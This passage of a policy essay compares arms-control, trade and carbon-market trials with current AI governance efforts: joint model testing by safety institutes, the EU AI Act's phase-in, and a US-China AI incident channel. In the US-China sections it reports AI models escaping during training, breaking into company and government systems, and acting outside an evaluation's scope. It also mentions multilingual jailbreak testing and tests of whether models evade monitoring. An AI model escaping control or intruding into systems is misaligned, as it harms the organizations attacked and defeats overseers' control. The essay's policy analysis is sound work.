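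Such delays and covers reassure an honest government, but they could also help a dishonest one. Nobody in the trials was hiding a weapons program, so the trials could not show how much these measures would help a government that was. Actual inspections have not shown this either, because no member requested an inspection of a suspected site in the convention's first 25 years. Syria joined in 2013, and inspectors later found that it had left parts of its chemical weapons program out of its declarations.

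### Does good verification bring agreement?

Some researchers hope that better verification will make new treaties possible. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, write that effective verification "could be a catalyst" for agreements, as they say it has been before, though they think it would take substantial political will. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, argue more cautiously that verification could widen the scope for cooperation between the two countries.

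The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is the clearest evidence that better verification may not be enough to bring a treaty into force. It takes effect only when all 44 countries named in an annex have ratified it, and in 2025 nine had not, including the United States, China, India and Russia. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, when many of the monitoring stations did not yet exist and doubts about detecting small tests were among the opponents' main arguments. In 2002 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that the full network could detect explosions well below one kiloton across most of the northern continents, but the Senate did not vote again in the next two decades. Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023, during its war against Ukraine. According to Wikipedia's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, countries that stay out usually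 point to a rival that has not ratified or to regional security, and more stations would not remove either objection.

Meanwhile the organization works much as if the treaty were in force. CTBTO (2025), the official report of its preparatory commission, lists 340 staff from 92 countries in a "Provisional Technical Secretariat". The monitoring network detected all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. But nobody can demand an inspection of a suspected test site until the treaty enters into force. The 51-member council that would decide whether to inspect (described in Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later*, 2026) does not yet exist. The organization has practiced such inspections in Kazakhstan and Jordan.

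The history of the threshold treaty also suggests that political will mattered more than technology. The companion treaty of 1976 already allowed inspectors to use the cable method on some peaceful explosions, so in principle the two countries could have run their joint experiment then. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* attributes the experiment to the thaw that followed Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985. The Soviet Union, which had long resisted foreign inspectors, let American seismologists set up instruments near its test site in 1986 and accepted mandatory inspections of suspected chemical weapons sites in 1987.

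The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons has no inspections. In the 1990s governments negotiated a protocol to add them, and several held trial visits to laboratories and drug factories. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put business secrets at risk. Trials had helped ease similar worries about chemical plants, but the American drug industry remained wary and the new administration did not want the protocol.

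Verification still mattered once governments wanted an agreement. Without credible ways to check compliance, it would have been much harder to ratify the threshold treaty or win Senate support for the chemical convention. Rehearsals also saved time. Negotiators finished the test ban treaty in less than three years, during a short period when the nuclear powers were willing to agree. When the talks began in 1994, seismologists had already been working on the network for 18 years. If they had started only then, the talks might have outlasted the willingness to agree, which had already weakened by 1999.

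A rehearsal can also give governments an excuse to wait. A progress report to the Conference on Disarmament (1986) records that delegations in Geneva disagreed about how the seismic work related to a treaty. Some saw the two as organically linked, while others said that the state of the talks was outside the scientists' responsibilities. Governments that opposed a ban could take part in the tests, call for more research and postpone negotiations. Dahlman writes that nobody saw the group's work as a substitute for negotiations or as a commitment to begin them. This limited role may have kept both sides of the Cold War in the group for 20 years, but it also left the group with no way to turn good results into talks.

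## GATT, a provisional agreement that stayed in force for 47 years

Like the organization that monitors nuclear tests, whose treaty has never entered into force, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) operated provisionally. World trade rested on it from 1948 to 1994. Under GATT, 23 countries cut their tariffs, which are taxes on imports, and accepted common trade rules. They meant to apply it only until a permanent trade organization existed, but that organization never came into being. Because GATT was a stopgap rather than a trial, nobody had set a date for judging or ending it.

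### Why governments did not wait

In 1945 the United States and Britain proposed an International Trade Organization, a United Nations agency that would work alongside the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. Its charter was to cover employment, investment, cartels and commodity agreements as well as tariffs. While diplomats were still drafting it, governments met in Geneva in 1947 and agreed on 45,000 tariff concessions. These covered $10 billion of trade, about a fifth of the world total, according to *The GATT years*, a history by the World Trade Organization, which took over from GATT in 1995.

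A tariff cut is worth little if the importing country then keeps the goods out with a quota or a special tax. The negotiators copied many of the draft charter's trade rules into GATT to guard against this. Part I contained the tariff concessions and a promise to treat all members equally. Part II contained the rules on quotas, internal taxes, subsidies and customs procedures. Part III dealt with matters such as amendments and withdrawal.

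Part II caused the difficulty, because some governments would have had to change their laws to comply. President Truman could cut tariffs under powers he already had, but only Congress could amend a statute. A memorandum to Truman, published in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1947, General; The United Nations*, lists the American changes and describes them as "mostly of a minor nature". Congress would have had to remove some taxes that discriminated against imports, change how customs officers valued goods, and make duties against subsidized imports optional instead of compulsory.

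The negotiators got around this with the Protocol of Provisional Application of 30 October 1947. Governments promised to apply Parts I and III in full, and Part II "to the fullest extent not inconsistent with existing legislation". Any government could withdraw on 60 days' notice. The WTO's *Provisional Application of the General Agreement*, a guide to GATT's documents and rulings, shows that the drafters expected the new organization's charter to replace Part II soon. They wrote that it would do so when it entered into force, but set no deadline for that.

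### A charter without a vote in Congress

Governments finished the charter of the International Trade Organization (ITO) in Havana in March 1948, and 53 countries signed the conference's final document. Toye, in *The International Trade Organization*, attributes the charter's failure mainly to American politics. To win over poorer countries, the US delegation had agreed that the ITO would have to approve some import quotas for new industries. American investors found the final text too weak in protecting them against expropriation. Protectionists saw the ITO as the beginning of a "superstate", while business groups that favored freer trade thought the charter allowed too many exceptions. Parts of organized labor also opposed it.

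Clair Wilcox, an American negotiator, believed the charter would stop other countries from doing many things that the United States neither did nor planned to do. This was a good answer to these critics, but he could not give it in public because those countries also had to ratify the charter.

Most governments waited to see what the United States would do. President Truman (1949) asked Congress to approve membership that April, but the Korean War began in June 1950 and took up the legislators' time. In December the administration gave up seeking approval.

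GATT made it easier to give up the charter of the International Trade Organization. In *The Secretary of State to Certain Diplomatic and Consular Offices*, a State Department telegram to American embassies, Secretary of State Dean Acheson explained that the government would back the programs with the best chance of early results, which meant GATT. He added that some details of the charter were by then obsolete. He also called GATT's provisional status a handicap and promised legislation to end it, but GATT remained provisional for another 44 years.

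### Laws older than the agreement

The protocol's clause on existing legislation could be read to exempt anything a government did under a law from before 30 October 1947. In 1949, governments agreed on a narrower reading, which protected an old law only if it left officials no choice. Officials could continue to tax imports more heavily than domestic goods if a statute required it, but not if the statute merely allowed it. Several delegations warned in 1957 that the broader reading would leave Part II with no binding force.

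Panels of experts and working groups of governments applied this test whenever one member complained about another.

| Measure | Protected? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil's higher taxes on some imports, 1949 | Yes | Only Brazil's Congress could change the rates |
| Belgium's charge on goods from countries without similar family allowances, 1952 | No | Officials had already exempted a country that did not fully qualify |
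| American limits on books printed abroad, 1984 | No | Congress had moved towards GATT's rules and then back |
| Norway's limits on imported apples and pears, 1989 | No | The 1934 law allowed the king to restrict imports but did not require it |
| Thailand's restrictions on imported cigarettes, 1990 | No | The law let officials grant import licences |

The American case concerned the Manufacturing Clause, a provision of copyright law from 1891 that protected American printers by restricting imports of certain American authors' books printed abroad. In 1976 Congress set the clause to expire on 1 July 1982, but in July 1982 it postponed the expiry. The European Community complained. The restriction was no tighter than it had been in 1947, so the panel had to decide whether a country could loosen an old law and later tighten it again.

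The panel ruled that the protocol was a "one-way street", meaning that a country could narrow an exempt breach but not widen it again. Suppose that in 1947 a country's law required a 30 percent tax on imported drinks and 10 percent on domestic ones. The 20-point gap would be exempt. If its parliament later cut the import tax to 22 percent, the gap would fall to 12 points, and 12 would become the new limit. Congress had never before given the Manufacturing Clause an expiry date, so the panel agreed with the Europeans that setting one was a change of policy. Postponing the date therefore broke the rules.

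No such rule protects the end dates for free allowances in the EU's carbon market, which legislators can postpone by passing another law. But a parliament may be less willing to take a step that the one-way rule stops it from reversing. Under GATT, a government could also ignore a ruling fairly easily, because dispute settlement was voluntary.

Nobody had a complete list of the exempt laws, because governments did not have to declare them. When GATT's members asked one another to list theirs in the 1950s, only 13 replied, and about half of those named any laws. Australia declared that it had none, but in 1962 it claimed the exemption for a ban on butter substitutes. The number of possible exemptions also grew as countries joined, since each new member could normally keep laws that existed when it signed its entry terms. Governments allowed this because they feared that an earlier cut-off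 date would discourage countries from joining.

According to Raghavan (1990), a journalist who covered the trade talks in Geneva, the clause's main benefit to the United States was protecting an old law on subsidized imports. Under GATT, a country could impose a duty on subsidized imports only if they injured its own producers. The American law required the duty without a test of injury. After 1979 the United States applied the test to countries that had signed a new code on subsidies, but not to the others, which were mostly developing countries. Officials had told Truman that the necessary change to the law was minor, but more than 40 years later Congress had still not applied the test to all countries.

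Members discussed ending the provisional arrangement in 1955, 1965, 1977 and 1990. In 1955 they agreed that a government could accept GATT permanently and still keep its exempt laws. This agreement should have made permanent acceptance easy, but it also gave other governments much less reason to press for it.

GATT had larger gaps than the clause. In 1955 the United States obtained a separate waiver, with no end date, for its limits on farm imports, and in the 1960s and 1970s governments negotiated an exception for textiles. Ending provisional application would have left both in place.

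### Why the exemptions ended in 1994

The exemptions ended with the Uruguay Round, the trade talks of 1986 to 1994 that created the World Trade Organization. The WTO's *General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade 1994* (1994) incorporates the 1947 text but leaves out the Protocol of Provisional Application and the matching clauses in later members' entry terms. With one exception, members could no longer keep a law that conflicted with GATT rules on the grounds that it predated their joining.

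In 1990 the European Community proposed phasing out the exemptions, which it called "fundamentally inequitable". On its own, this would have required the United States to give up an advantage for nothing in return, but gains elsewhere in a larger package could offset the loss. Suppose the exemptions were worth 5 to the American government and new rules on services and patents were worth 20. It would reject a deal that only ended the exemptions, but it would gain 15 from a package that also included the new rules. The WTO gives a similar explanation for why governments could agree on farm reform in the same round.

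Governments also had to accept the whole package. After the previous round, in the 1970s, each country could choose which of the new codes to sign, and most codes drew only a minority of countries, mainly industrialized ones. *The Transformation of World Trade* (Pauwelyn 2005) counts more than thirty WTO agreements, all but two of which bind every member.

A country might still have preferred to stay in the old GATT on its old terms. The United States and other governments closed off that option by announcing that they would leave, which the 1947 protocol let them do on 60 days' notice. In December 1994 GATT's members decided to end the old arrangement a year after the WTO agreement took effect. A developing country that refused the new obligations would therefore have lost its treaty rights in the largest markets. The package worked partly because it offered something to everyone and partly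 because countries wanted to avoid that loss.

Before the switch to the new treaty, only four countries had given notice of withdrawal from the provisional agreement (China, Lebanon, Syria and Liberia, all between 1950 and 1953). The short notice period mattered much more during the switch, when it helped the largest traders move everyone to the new treaty.

### The exemption for American ships

The exception in GATT 1994 covers laws that ban foreign-built ships from commercial use between points in a country's own waters, provided they predate the country's GATT membership. The wording is general, but it fits the Jones Act, the 1920 American law that reserves domestic shipping for vessels built in the United States.

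This exemption has more conditions than the old ones. The United States may renew the law but loses the exemption if it makes the law more restrictive. It must report each year on deliveries of the ships the exemption covers. Other members may place proportionate limits on American-built ships. WTO members had to review whether the reasons for the exemption still held within five years, and must do so every two years after that.

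The reviews have not ended the Jones Act exemption. Kanth (2025) reported in *WTO* that China and South Korea called for its termination at a WTO meeting in December 2025. The European Union, which had earlier said that the Jones Act "no longer serves a legitimate purpose", did not join them, and the United States seemed unconcerned. The exemption has no end date and the WTO usually decides by consensus, so it continues after each review unless members agree to stop it. If it instead expired every two years unless members renewed it, the United States would have to win their consent each time.

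### What the stopgap achieved

Tariffs fell substantially under GATT despite its exemptions. In *The GATT's Starting Point*, Bown and Irwin (2015) estimate that the main participants' average tariff in 1947 was about 22 percent. Many accounts give 40 percent, a figure Bown and Irwin traced to a World Bank report that gave no source. By 1964 the average for the largest members was about 15 percent. The 1970s round cut average tariffs on industrial goods in nine major markets by a third, to 4.7 percent. These averages cover different countries and goods, so they show the direction of change better than its exact size.

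Bown and Irwin call the early cuts modest. They also credit GATT with holding governments to the lower rates, spreading the rule of equal treatment, and providing a place to negotiate. World trade grew by about 8 percent a year in the 1950s and 1960s, although some postwar recovery would have happened without GATT. Membership rose from 23 to 128, according to McRae's *General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (2021).

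If governments had waited for the full organization, they would probably have had no joint agreement. The United States could have continued to sign separate deals with individual countries, which by 1938 covered 60 percent of its foreign trade. But Toye finds that these deals had left average American tariffs high and had done little to reduce discrimination between trading partners. Without GATT to fall back on, Truman might have fought harder for the charter, but its opponents objected to its contents, and a harder fight would not have changed the text.

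The agreement's looseness may also have been an advantage. Goldstein and Sykes, a political scientist and a legal scholar at Stanford, argue that the original GATT was more flexible than the WTO. In their view, the WTO's all-or-nothing package, consensus decisions and assertive appeals body weakened American support for it over two decades. If they are right, the bargain that ended the exemptions also made the new system harder to adjust.

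GATT's drafters tied its end to the charter, which Congress could block simply by not voting on it. After 1950 no government had to decide whether to continue the provisional arrangement, so the countries with exempt laws never had to defend those laws as a whole. A fixed end date would have forced that decision. It might have ended GATT, but renewal was a realistic prospect, since Congress repeatedly renewed the president's tariff-cutting powers, which also expired every few years. Without an end date, the temporary rule could last until governments agreed on a bargain large enough to replace it, and that bargain took seven and a half years to negotiate.

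## Trials already under way in AI governance

Several groups have proposed treaties that would limit the development of advanced AI, but governments have so far tried only smaller steps. Since 2024, public testing institutes have examined the same models to see whether their results match. Companies have answered a common questionnaire about their safety practices. The EU has brought in a law in stages, and the United States and China have promised to warn each other of serious incidents. Of these four, only the EU's law can cost a participant money, as GATT did when it changed what importers paid, even though it was also provisional.

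### Several institutes test the same model

An AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. In November 2024, Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States launched a network of these institutes at a meeting in San Francisco. China did not join. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

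The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first exercise of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a pilot timed for the network's launch. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download. The tests covered general academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and whether the model made things up when answering questions about a text it was given.

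Singapore led a larger exercise in early 2025. Testers gave two downloadable models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. They tried to get help with violent and non-violent crime, private information or copyrighted material, or to make the models ignore their safeguards. The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and the differences varied by type of harm.

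Human reviewers and a second AI model graded the answers and sometimes disagreed. Such disagreements matter most when harmful answers are rare. Suppose 50 of a model's 1,000 answers are harmful. An AI grader that catches 80 percent of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 5 percent of the safe ones will flag about 88 answers, more than half of them safe. The participants recommended clearer instructions for human reviewers, more testing of the prompts that tell the AI grader what to look for, and translations that make sense in the local culture.

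In mid-2025 the network turned to AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own using software tools. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on hacking. The participants cared more about how to run such tests than about the scores, because small choices in method can change a score a great deal. For example, suppose an agent has a 10 percent chance of solving any given hacking task on each attempt. An institute that allows one attempt per task will find that the agent solves about 10 percent of them, while one that allows ten attempts will find that it solves about 65 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If a treaty restricted agents that solve more than half the tasks, the two institutes would reach opposite verdicts on the same agent.

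These exercises tested measurement, and the participants had nothing at stake. No company's release plans depended on the results, and anyone could already download the models used in the first two exercises. The seismologists' tests before the nuclear test ban were similar. They also involved only cooperative partners, but those partners came from both sides of the Cold War. The AI network's reports on its two 2025 exercises list nine participants, not including the United States, so the two countries with the most capable models were both missing from the later rounds.

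### A questionnaire for AI companies

In October 2023 the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, published a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. It came out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 had started that year under Japan's presidency. The code asks companies to identify and reduce risks, report on what their systems can and cannot do, and invest in security, among other things. At first nobody collected information on whether companies followed the code.

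The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, designed a reporting form and tried it out from July to September 2024 with 20 organizations from ten countries. Participants found some of the questions repetitive and wanted clearer definitions of terms such as "advanced AI systems". They also asked the OECD to align the form with commitments they had already made, to avoid reporting the same things twice. The OECD revised the form and opened it for use in February 2025.

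In April 2025 the OECD published the first reports, again from about 20 organizations. The organizations included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, several large Japanese companies such as NEC and NTT, and some small firms that do not develop leading models.

The Hiroshima pilot tested the form and the website that hosts the answers. It worked well enough for the OECD to find and fix faults in the questions before the public launch. In the climate convention's pilot, governments found similar faults in their form only after they had started reporting.

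The pilot could not test whether the answers were true, and neither can the final version, because companies describe their own practices and no outsider checks them. If one company writes that it tests its models for dangerous abilities and another lists each test with its result, the form accepts both answers. Companies face no penalty for not reporting, so those with the least to show can stay away. Journalists, investors and regulators can still use the reports to hold companies to what they have said in public.

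### Europe's law in stages

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties start on different dates. Legislators wrote the final duties into the law from the start, so the Act is a gradual phase-in rather than a pilot under the emissions trading handbook's definition. They have since changed some of the dates.

| Duties | Original start | After the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
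| Ban on certain practices, such as scoring people by their social behavior | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for makers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for makers of general-purpose models | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Duties for AI in products that already have safety rules, such as lifts | August 2027 | August 2028 |

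Makers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, must document how the models work, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk", and its maker must also assess and reduce serious dangers and report serious incidents.

Independent experts used comments from about a thousand participants to write a code of practice that explains how to meet these duties. The Act called for the code by May 2025, but the Commission published it on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went further than the law. Companies that don't sign have to show in some other way that they comply.

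The Commission could not fine these companies for the first year. Its AI Office, which supervises them, said it would treat signatories that had not yet met every commitment as acting in good faith and would help them comply. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, restrict a model or take it off the market, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

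That year mainly tested institutions. The AI Office could find out whether the code was workable and whether its own staff could assess what companies sent in. The year also partly tested companies' behavior, because their duties already applied and they knew when fines would become possible. This made it more demanding than aviation's pilot, in which airlines owed nothing. But companies send most of their safety documents to the AI Office in confidence, so outsiders can't tell how much the companies changed their behavior. By contrast, the EU carbon market's trial produced public, verified emissions figures.

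### Does a staged start invite delay?

In early July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the European Commission to delay the EU AI Act's main duties by two years. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause and no grace period. In November the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported that month. The first of those duties would otherwise have applied six days later.

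The companies had also asked, at the same time, for a pause on the same law's duties for general-purpose models, but they did not get it. Those duties were only a month away and affected few companies, and the code of practice was nearly finished. The high-risk duties were more than a year away and affected thousands of companies and public bodies across the EU. Those companies needed technical standards to show that they complied, and the European standards organizations were well behind schedule. Many governments had also not yet appointed the authorities that would enforce the rules.

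A staged start therefore gives opponents more time, but time alone was probably not enough. The missing standards gave the Commission a respectable reason to agree. Without standards, a company would have had to guess what the law required and risk a fine if it guessed wrong. Other explanations are possible. By the autumn of 2025, the political mood had also turned against regulation, and the American government was criticizing the EU's digital rules.

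A single start date for the whole Act might have been worse, because legislators would have had to choose between enforcing the high-risk rules without standards and postponing the entire law. Since the Act came in stages, the bans and the duties for general-purpose models could start on time, and only the high-risk rules were delayed.

The postponement still left a company that had spent money to be ready by August 2026 with little advantage over a competitor that had waited, and gave it reason to doubt the new dates. Europe's steelmakers had a similar experience when the EU proposed to extend free allowances. The standards organizations and national authorities have also missed a deadline with little consequence, and the amendment gives them 16 more months for most high-risk uses.

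### What Washington and Beijing agreed

American and Chinese officials held a first round of government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but no second round followed under President Biden. The two governments discussed the idea of such talks again when President Trump met President Xi in Beijing in May 2026, but did not formalize it, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026).

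The subject became more urgent that July, when a large group of OpenAI models escaped during training and broke into the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists this and several other cases, including some involving Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot. Relations between the United States and China were also getting worse. On 8 September, American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of training their models on the output of American ones, which China denied.

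On 20 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent said afterwards that the two countries had established a dialogue on AI and that the United States had proposed a system for reporting incidents that could threaten national security. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the AI discussion at that month's trade talks the first held under the two countries' trade consultations.

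Trump and Xi confirmed the plan when Xi visited Washington a few days later. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), listed AI seventh and covered it in three sentences. The two countries would establish a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", hold the next exchange in November, and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House text, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost the same, but it uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and schedules the next exchange "by November 2026".

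### What came of the November round

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary had not mentioned either subject. A week later the governments had still not announced a date for the exchange, according to EconoTimes's *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

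Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific countries. Three accounts of what they agreed about AI differ considerably.

- Trump told NBC that they wanted at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what these would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).
- Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without a human being involved, as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).
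- Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported only that Xi had called for closer coordination on safety risks and for keeping AI under human control.

Neither Xinhua's report nor Bessent's remarks mentioned a separate session of the dialogue or said that the incident channel was working. The point about military decisions could be the most important result. It would go further than a 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Bessent described it in a television interview, and Xinhua's report did not mention military decisions. A public text would show whether the two governments have different things in mind.

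The meeting also took place during a dispute over technology. Three days earlier, the United States had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. On the day of the meeting, Trump said he opposed global regulation that could control AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

### An incident channel without a definition of an incident

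EconoTimes points out that the governments have not said who will staff the channel, which incidents they must report, or what either side should do after an alert. Four cases from the summer of 2026 show how much depends on defining which incidents must be reported. The German Marshall Fund describes three, and EconoTimes describes the fourth, in Australia.

| What happened | What a reporting rule would have to settle |
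|---|---|
| OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face | Whether China needs to hear about an American model that attacked an American company |
| An OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government website with health statistics | Whether harm in a third country counts |
| Anthropic found out only later that its models had compromised three organizations | Whether the time limit runs from the event or from its discovery |
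| Moonshot's Kimi K3 acted outside the intended scope of a safety evaluation | Whether governments report near misses |

In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche worries that without shared criteria one government could mistake a technical accident for an attack. Suppose a Chinese model escapes from a test and breaks into an American power company. If China reports it within hours, American officials have some reason to believe it was an accident, but an explanation that comes after they find the intrusion themselves will sound like an excuse.

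Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that the channel could work without strategic trust because it rests on shared vulnerabilities. Sun suggested fixed points of contact, categories of incident and emergency procedures. Two rivals could agree on these without revealing how their models work. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom EconoTimes also cites, similarly thinks cooperation might begin with non-sensitive technical information.

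Earlier lines of communication have sometimes failed. In 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Channels can also fail for routine reasons, as the seismologists found in 1984 when many of their messages did not arrive. Practice alerts would reveal routine faults, but not whether a government would answer in a crisis.

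Governments may also have little to report, since companies run the models and know first when something goes wrong. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore told Lim and Kok that private companies were the missing element. Unless the law requires a company to tell its own government quickly, an official in Washington or Beijing may learn of an accident from the news. Neither country loses anything by agreeing to the channel, but an alert in an emergency puts the government that sends it at a disadvantage, because it tells a rival that one of the sender's leading companies has lost control of a model.

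The US-China dialogue has so far tested mainly whether the two countries are willing to keep meeting, and they did better on that in 2026 than in the previous two years. The new channel will test institutions once it is running, and the dialogue might later test measurement if the countries compare how they evaluate models. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, who saw the emphasis on working-level contacts as an effort to make stability more durable.

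The AI talks still depend on the wider relationship. They began within the trade consultations, and the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Frequent meetings between trade officials keep AI on the agenda, but a new tariff dispute could stop both the trade and AI talks.

The September texts also have no end date, review or mention of a later agreement. The arrangement is not yet a pilot by the definition used for international trials, because neither government has said that a binding rule should follow. The two governments disagree about where such a rule would come from. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) quotes a Chinese spokesperson who wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, while Trump rejects global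 rules of the kind the UN might write.

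## Where AI differs from carbon, trade and weapons

The United States and China have agreed to warn each other of AI accidents, but not to limit anything. If they or other governments try out a limit, nearly all the experience they can draw on will come from carbon markets, tariffs and weapons. Writers disagree about how much of it applies to AI.

Christoph (2026), in the World Economic Forum article *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, recommends the EU carbon market as a model. A regulator would cap the computation available for high-stakes training runs, and developers would trade permits for it. Christoph accepts that Europe's market began with too many permits and a price crash, but argues that imperfect pricing works better than none. Stilinovic, Bailo and Hutchinson (2025), in *AI is moving fast*, also look to climate policy for ways to keep AI in check.

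*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) takes the opposite view. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The essay argues that agreements on overfishing and climate change become easier to negotiate over time, because countries deal with each other repeatedly and see the damage. With AGI, the damage may come too late to change anyone's mind, and a country that breaks the agreement could gain enormously.

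### No common unit for risk

Governments could add up the emissions of a steelworks and a power station because both emit the same gas. AI risks have no common unit. One model might help a terrorist design a pathogen and another might evade its supervisors, and nobody knows how to add the two dangers. The Ethics Centre similarly contrasts AI with climate science, which has thermometers, satellites, ice cores and decades of mature research.

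Even measuring a model's capability is hard. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that one degree Celsius is always the same amount of extra heat, while a point on an AI test has no fixed meaning.

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it does so. Companies would not cross a limit until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for good results. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal 2026) gives the figures Kaplan used for four OpenAI models.

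| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is more capable. Companies also measure loss on their own data, so OpenAI's figures cannot be compared directly with Anthropic's.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a company could get around a limit on pre-training loss by training a very capable model that never writes the letter Z, which would make its measured loss infinite. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues still support a loss limit, because companies could start with an incomplete standard and amend it.

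Kaplan would instead combine a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Drafters of a limit can set a separate threshold for each measure, but a market needs a common unit so that traders can exchange one company's risk for another's.

Christoph tries to solve this by adjusting the number of permits each company needs. If two companies planned training runs of the same size, one with strong safeguards might need permits for 80 percent of its computation and the other for 150 percent. Independent evaluators would have to turn their judgment of each company's safety into a percentage, and nobody knows how to make that measurement. Companies would have good reason to lobby over the percentages, as European manufacturers have over free allowances.

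### Counting computation instead

Computation, or compute, is the closest thing AI has to a tonne of carbon dioxide. Cloud companies already log and bill it by the hour for each chip. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶.

Compute is an imperfect measure because developers keep finding ways to do more with less of it. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the compute needed to reach a given pretraining loss fell about threefold a year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms were becoming about six times more efficient each year.

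Improvements in training methods have a large effect on a fixed threshold. An H100, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, about 32,000 chips would need three months to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. The next table shows how many chips a developer would need to train an equally capable model in the same time as methods improve.

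| | Threefold gain a year | Sixfold gain a year |
|---|---|---|
| When the trial begins | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| After one year | 11,000 | 5,300 |
| After two years | 3,600 | 900 |
| After three years | 1,200 | 150 |

A carbon regulator would face the same problem if each tonne of carbon dioxide did three to six times more damage every year.

In December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ operations. Outside estimates had typically been too high. A trial that copied the 10²⁶ threshold in Biden's order would have missed most of those models. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called this really bad news for agreements that rely on checking compute. A commenter replied that the statement covered only most of the models, so the strongest may have used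 more, and that the damage to such agreements depends on how much compute dangerous abilities require.

Governments could lower the threshold every year, but they would soon have to monitor thousands of small computing centers. Capping compute also would not stop methods from improving. Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* examines 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow such progress dramatically.

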